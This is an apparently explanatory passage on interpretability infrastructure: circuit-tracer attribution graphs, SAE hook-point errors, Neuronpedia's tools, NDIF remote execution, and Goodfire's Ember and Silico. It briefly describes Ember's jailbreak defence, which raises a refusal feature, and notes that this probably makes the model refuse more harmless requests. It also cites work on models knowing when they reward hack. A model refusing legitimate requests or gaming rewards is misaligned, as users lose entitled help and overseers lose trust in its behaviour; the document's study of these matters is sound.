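3. **Compute influence.** Working backwards from a feature, the library calculates exactly how much each earlier item contributed. If a Texas feature has the value 4 and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature, its contribution is 2.
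4. **Prune.** By default, the library considers up to 7,500 features, which could have as many as 28 million connections. It keeps the features that account for 80% of the total influence and the connections that account for 98%.
5. **Display and test.** The user explores the graph on Neuronpedia or in a local browser, groups similar features and changes their values to see whether the output changes as expected.

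Hanna and colleagues tried this on Gemma 2 2B with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin", and the model gave Austin a probability of 44%. They then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set some California features to ten times the values they had on a matching prompt about Oakland. Sacramento became the most likely answer, at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. This is good evidence that these features can determine which state's capital the model names. But the changes were far larger than anything in a normal run, so it is weaker evidence of how much the features usually contribute.

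Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. Because the library freezes attention, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to a later word but not why the model attended to "Dallas". In April 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that also split attention into readable features, using a method from OpenMOSS. Large error nodes are another limitation because nobody can interpret them. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and Hanna and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs to explain a whole task.

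Their 2025 paper tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion in earlier open-source work. To save GPU memory, the library keeps the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them. The documentation for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0, a package built from a fork of the main project, now also lists transcoders for GPT-OSS 20B and for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

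circuit-tracer runs on both TransformerLens and nnsight. TransformerLens is the default, and is faster and uses less memory. nnsight supports most Hugging Face models and is the only option for Gemma 3, but the documentation still calls this backend experimental and warns that some functions may be missing. The default backend is built on `HookedTransformer`, the older class that the TransformerLens maintainers plan to remove in their next major version. circuit-tracer's developers will have to rewrite that part or stay on an old version of TransformerLens.

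### The wrong hook point and unfinished releases

An SAE gives meaningful results only on activations from the point in the model where it was trained. SAELens accepts any array of the right width, and the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers at every layer. If a researcher gives the layer 12 SAE activations from layer 11, the code runs without an error and returns plausible but wrong features.

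Layer numbering makes this mistake easy. Hugging Face puts the token embeddings first in its list of hidden states, so entry 12 is the stream entering layer 12, and entry 13 is the stream leaving it. An SAE's name may not identify the hook point either. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* warns in its sample code that the name "won't always be a hook point", and the release states its layer convention separately. The model's weights must also match those used to train the SAE, because weight centring changes the stream. Comparing the rebuilt activations with the originals on ordinary text is a good check. If the error is much larger than the SAE's published figure, the hook point or the weights are probably wrong.

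Appearing on Neuronpedia does not guarantee quality. The site marks OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer as a beta release, and Lin and colleagues warn that the work "has not yet been fully validated" and advise caution before using it for research. When Chanin and colleagues announced Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026, some models still lacked dashboards and labels, so a search might have found nothing only because the feature had no label yet.

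### Whether SAE features are the right unit

All of this work assumes that SAE features are a good way to divide up what a model computes. *Announcing Neuronpedia* asks "what if SAEs suck?" and answers that, if so, the site should help people find out quickly. Neuronpedia hosts some of the evidence against SAEs, including AxBench, a Stanford benchmark on which even simple methods steered models better than SAEs did.

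In 2026 Neuronpedia added several ways of studying a model that do not depend on SAEs:

| Method | What the user sees | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoders (May) | A description in English of the activations at one token | The description can be false |
| HeadVis (June) | Which earlier tokens an attention head looks at | Covers attention only |
| Jacobian Lens (July) | Words that the activations at one layer are pushing towards | Limited to single words |
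| MLP neurons (November) | Texts that activate one of the model's own units | One neuron may respond to several concepts |

A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models from Anthropic. The first turns activations into text, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text. Lin and Chanin warn that the text can include fabricated details, even when it contains enough information for a good reconstruction. They also gave the first model the directions of SAE features and sometimes got reasonable labels, though they had "no idea why". This could become a cheaper way to label SAE features.

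HeadVis, also from Anthropic, shows how an attention head links pairs of tokens, which ordinary feature dashboards are not designed to show. Lin and Chanin (2026) use it in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* to find a head in Qwen 3.5 0.8B that helps the model repeat a beetle's Latin name by attending to the name's previous occurrence. The site has pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

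The Jacobian Lens estimates how activations in the middle of a model affect its final layer, and converts the result into a ranked list of words. In an example from Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a Qwen model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spiders" ranked first, although the word was not in the question. The lens has to be fitted once for each model, and Neuronpedia provides fitted versions for 36.

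In November, Neuronpedia returned to its original subject with a much larger release of plain neurons. It now covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models. Neurons are part of the model, so they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. However, one neuron can respond to several different concepts, which is the problem SAEs were meant to solve. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that explanations written in a single pass often miss these different concepts, and proposes sorting a neuron's activations into groups before explaining them.

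These additions have not replaced SAEs. Neuronpedia added 14 new SAEs in May and June 2026, for models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented another SAE design in June. SAEs offer a fixed list of directions that a researcher can search, label and steer with, while the Jacobian Lens and natural language autoencoders are better suited to examining what a model represents at a particular token.

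## Using a model on someone else's machines

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. The larger versions of the A100 and H100, two GPUs common in research, hold 80 GB each, so a laboratory needs at least two to load the model, plus some memory for its activations. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model in that series, takes up 810 GB. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve these figures, but rounding the parameters changes the activations the researcher wants to study.

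The alternative is a hosted service, whose operator loads the model and accepts requests over the internet. The services differ in how much of the model a user can access.

| Service | What the user sends | What the user can read or change | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | nnsight code | Almost any internal value of a loaded model | Researchers and teachers with a US link, free |
| Neuronpedia | A request for a built-in operation | Features and steering vectors on chosen models | Anyone, free |
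| Ember (closed) | Features and strengths | SAE features of two Llama models | Formerly open to developers |
| Silico | A task for an AI agent | The customer's own model | Paying customers |

### NDIF

To repeat the Eiffel Tower experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, a researcher puts the new model's name, its layer names and `remote=True` in the nnsight code. nnsight packs the experiment into a message and sends it to NDIF's front-end server, which forwards it to the GPUs holding the model. NDIF has split the model's weights into slices called shards. The first shard passes the whole experiment to the others, and each shard runs it on its own slice. The first shard then gathers the results and places them in a store, and the researcher's computer downloads them when it is notified that the job has finished.

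The server returns only values marked with `.save()`, so doing calculations there can reduce the amount of data to download. The residual stream of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 numbers per token, so saving one layer's stream for a million tokens would mean downloading about 16 GB. If the user needs only the average score of the word "Paris", the server can calculate it and return a single number.

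NDIF keeps one copy of each model in memory and runs everyone's experiments on it. An intervention applies only to the request that contains it, so one user's steering vector does not affect another user's results. On an ordinary academic cluster, each researcher reserves whole machines and loads a private copy, even for an experiment that lasts less than a second.

Sharing a model this way creates a security problem. According to *NNsight and NDIF*, Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, let researchers run any code they liked, so each needed a separate copy of the model. NDIF's original design avoided the problem by accepting only a graph of operations. Current versions of nnsight work with the user's code instead, so NDIF has to restrict that code in other ways.

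The same paper compares NDIF with running nnsight on one's own GPU machine. The developers tested both with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. They used 32 prompts and a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On their own machine, loading time grew almost in proportion to the model's size. On NDIF, loading time was negligible because the model was already in memory, but communication added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models of about 3 billion parameters or more.

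Most of this advantage comes from skipping the loading step. In another of the paper's tests, nnsight took about 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B onto a machine with four H100s and a third of a second to patch it. A researcher who loads a model once and runs hundreds of experiments on it would gain much less from NDIF.

The developers also tested Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast at ordinary text processing, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changed activations on the server, whereas Petals had to send them to the user's computer to be changed and then sent back. Both systems ran as private installations, so the test doesn't show how long users wait on the public service.

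NDIF now runs on H200s (141 GB of memory each) and A40s (48 GB each) in the Delta cluster. A 70-billion-parameter model would nearly fill one H200, and Llama 3.1 405B needs at least six. The developers ran a pilot programme with the 405B model, but NDIF preloads only a selection of models, so researchers should check that a model is available before designing an experiment around it.

NDIF users sign in through CILogin, which accepts university accounts. They also need permission from the model's owner, because nnsight first downloads the model, without its weights, from Hugging Face, where companies such as Meta control access. NDIF doesn't offer access to closed models such as Claude, but its developers have encouraged commercial providers to adopt its design.

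### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia's users choose from a fixed set of operations, such as looking up a feature, testing it on new text or steering with it. The site's Python library lets them run these operations from their own code. In the library's published example, the user uploads a vector for dinosaurs, which is added at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a strength of 44. The user then asks the model for a one-sentence story and gets one about the last dinosaur. The reply includes a link to the same steering set-up on the website.

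The example identifies the location as `hook_resid_pre`, the older TransformerLens name for the residual stream entering a layer. In TransformerLens 3 the same place is `blocks.20.hook_in`. A researcher who computed a vector from the stream leaving layer 20 should upload it for layer 21, since the same stream enters that layer. As with an SAE, using the wrong layer would not cause an error. The strength of 44 isn't a good default for other vectors, since it scales the vector and some vectors are much longer than others.

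Neuronpedia identifies every feature by its model, source and index. In `gemma-2-2b/3-gemmascope-att-16k/4232`, the source is a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on the attention output at layer 3, and the index is 4232. Uploading a vector requires a free API key.

These built-in operations cover many common experiments, but a researcher who wants to patch activations from one prompt into another, or change a layer only when a feature is active, will probably need nnsight.

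### Ember

Goodfire launched Ember on 23 December 2024 for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. It was an API built around SAE features with readable names. Its early users included the online retailer Rakuten and two AI safety companies, Apollo Research and Haize Labs. Goodfire called it the first hosted API for mechanistic interpretability. Neuronpedia makes the same claim for its own API, which opened nine months earlier. Goodfire has a better case if the claim is limited to large models such as Llama 3.3 70B.

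Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how feature steering worked in the chat demo that preceded Ember. An SAE does not rebuild activations perfectly, so the original activations h are the reconstruction plus an error ε:

h = W_dec z + b_dec + ε

The user changes the feature values from z to z′, and the program leaves the error alone:

h′ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + ε

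Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

h′ − h = W_dec (z′ − z)

Raising one feature from 2 to 5 therefore adds three times that feature's direction to the activations. This is the same as adding a steering vector. Anything the SAE failed to capture stays unchanged.

The demo suggested features to change by calculating how strongly each one affected the score of the word the model had chosen. Some features were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Strengthening a behaviour usually took one feature, but suppressing it often took several, perhaps because the SAE had split the concept among near-duplicate features or because later layers restored what the user had removed.

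Ember added Auto Steer, which took a short description of the desired behaviour and chose the features and strengths itself. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* describes a simpler test, in which researchers used a single feature to make the model talk like a pirate and asked it about the Andromeda galaxy. At a strength of 0.4 a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 the galaxy's size was wrong, but most facts were still right. At 1.0 many facts were wrong, and some quantities were in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong.

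Goodfire used Claude to grade the answers, and Claude still gave the last one a high score. The grading instructions covered coherence and pirate style but not accuracy, so anyone who relies on an automatic grader when steering a model should measure factual accuracy separately.

Goodfire's launch announcement also gave two examples of practical uses, one of which was financial sentiment analysis. A small decision tree using three features of Llama 3.1 8B ("partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion") was 75% accurate with little tuning. The result is encouraging for such a simple and readable classifier, but it needs a baseline. If three-quarters of the texts had the same label, always choosing that label would be just as accurate.

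The other example was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When Ember detected a jailbreak pattern, it turned up a feature for refusal. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful requests, and reported a drastic improvement with no loss of performance. But turning up a refusal feature usually makes a model refuse more harmless requests too, and a test made up of harmful requests doesn't measure that.

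### Goodfire's filter

Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% of those in the Llama 3.3 70B SAE before users could see them. These figures include dead features, which are never active, so they don't show how many features Goodfire considered harmful. Goodfire listed dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour as its targets. It also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote.

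The reason was potential misuse. Goodfire had trained the SAEs on a large set of real chatbot conversations, some of which contained graphic descriptions of crimes. A user could have strengthened the matching features to make the model produce similar descriptions. Goodfire thought these models were not capable enough for the release of their SAEs to meaningfully increase larger dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

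The filter was a particular problem for safety researchers, who often want to study the features it removed. Someone investigating why a model gave a malicious answer might have found only minor causes because the main one was missing from the list. Goodfire let safety researchers apply by email for the unfiltered SAEs and judged each request individually. NDIF avoids this problem because its users supply their own SAEs.

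### Ember's closure and Silico

By February 2026 Goodfire had withdrawn both the demo and the public API, and Ember had become the name of a broader platform for selected partners. People who had built experiments on the API had to move them. They could do so because Goodfire had openly released SAEs for both Llama models on 10 January 2025. Neuronpedia hosts the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Browsing its stored dashboards needs no GPU, but live steering works only while someone keeps a 140 GB model running, so users should test steering before relying on it. Anyone with enough hardware can also load the SAE directly.

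Silico, Goodfire's next product, opened for early access in April 2026. Goodfire says Silico's agent plans experiments on a customer's model, runs them and reports the results. A company might ask it why a model fails on certain inputs, or whether a prediction depends on real biology or on a quirk of the dataset. Silico is for organisations that train or fine-tune their own models, whereas Ember's users picked from features Goodfire had already found in two public models.

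In August 2026, *Thinking in Silico*, from the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, gave the price for companies as $1,000 per seat per month. A team of five would pay $60,000 a year. That is far less than Goodfire's custom research projects, which can cost millions of dollars, but a large sum for most academic groups. The host also reported that special prices and grants for safety researchers were coming soon. In September, the site menu on Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) had a link for research access, but Goodfire does not appear to have announced any grants.

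Goodfire also works inside companies whose models outsiders cannot download. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will use its platform to monitor training runs, find faults and work on alignment. The work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked like contract work. The intended audience supports that reading, since an independent assessment would normally be written for people outside the company.

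OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but Goodfire reportedly declined. A sale could have left other labs depending on a competitor for interpretability tools.

### Private and public infrastructure

Goodfire's best argument for commercial infrastructure is its work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. To train an SAE, Goodfire's engineers needed the activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens. The company's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten of these machines finished the job in about six hours, and the compressed activations filled about 33 TB. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken nearly a week.

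The engineers modified the inference engine SGLang. They ran the model only on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. They recorded the residual stream at a point where the eight GPUs had already combined their partial results, so there was nothing to reassemble. The program copied the activations to spare GPU memory so that the model could keep running. Background processes then moved them to ordinary memory, sorted them by document and wrote them to disk. Goodfire could use the resulting SAE to steer the model's written reasoning as the model produced it.

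Few university groups have 80 GPUs or engineers who can modify an inference engine, and a company can spread the cost of both over many customers. The free vLLM-Lens plug-in is an alternative to commercial software. It can also handle a trillion-parameter model, although its developers tested it on a much smaller job.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024), Bau, who leads NDIF, argues that both of the usual ways of releasing a model have problems. Independent researchers cannot examine a model's internals if a company keeps the weights secret, but a company that publishes the weights can never take them back, even when people use the model to cause serious harm. Bau therefore argues for shared public infrastructure, where the host keeps the weights and researchers study and modify the model's activations remotely.

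Bau also wants the host to be neutral. A company that has fine-tuned a model on valuable data may not want to hand it to an AI developer that could become a competitor. The National Science Foundation has no such commercial interest. Bau argues that most academics cannot run even published models above about 100 billion parameters unless they share hardware.

To prevent theft of the weights, Bau proposes limiting how much data users can download. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per parameter, so if all users together could download 2 GB a day, copying it would take 1,000 days. The limit would suit patching and probing, which return small results, but not a job like Goodfire's, whose 33 TB of activations is more than 16 times the size of those weights. A user would have to train the SAE on the host's machines and could occupy them for hours.

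NDIF has carried out only part of this plan so far. It gives academics access to large open-weight models, but it does not host closed models, for which a neutral host would be most useful. For now, research on closed models depends on private agreements like the one between Goodfire and OpenAI.

### Queues, limits and closures

On NDIF, a job may have to wait for other users' jobs, or the model may not be loaded. Debugging on a small local model first limits the delay. The service also depends on an NSF award, which will eventually end. NDIF's server code is public, so a university could run its own copy, but it would have to supply the GPUs.

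Neuronpedia limits API requests, which matters most for large jobs. Testing 16,384 features on ten prompts each, with one request per test, would take 163,840 requests, or almost two days at one per second. A private copy of the site is better for work on that scale. Neuronpedia depends on grants and donations, but its code and much of its data would remain available if the public site closed.

Users of a commercial service can lose access to their work. Ember's users could recover some of theirs only because Goodfire had released the SAEs. Anyone using a hosted service should record the exact model, SAE, layer, feature number and steering strength for each result, since a feature's name alone is not enough to repeat the experiment elsewhere. Silico's customers should also keep the code and data behind the agent's findings so they can check those findings after a subscription ends.
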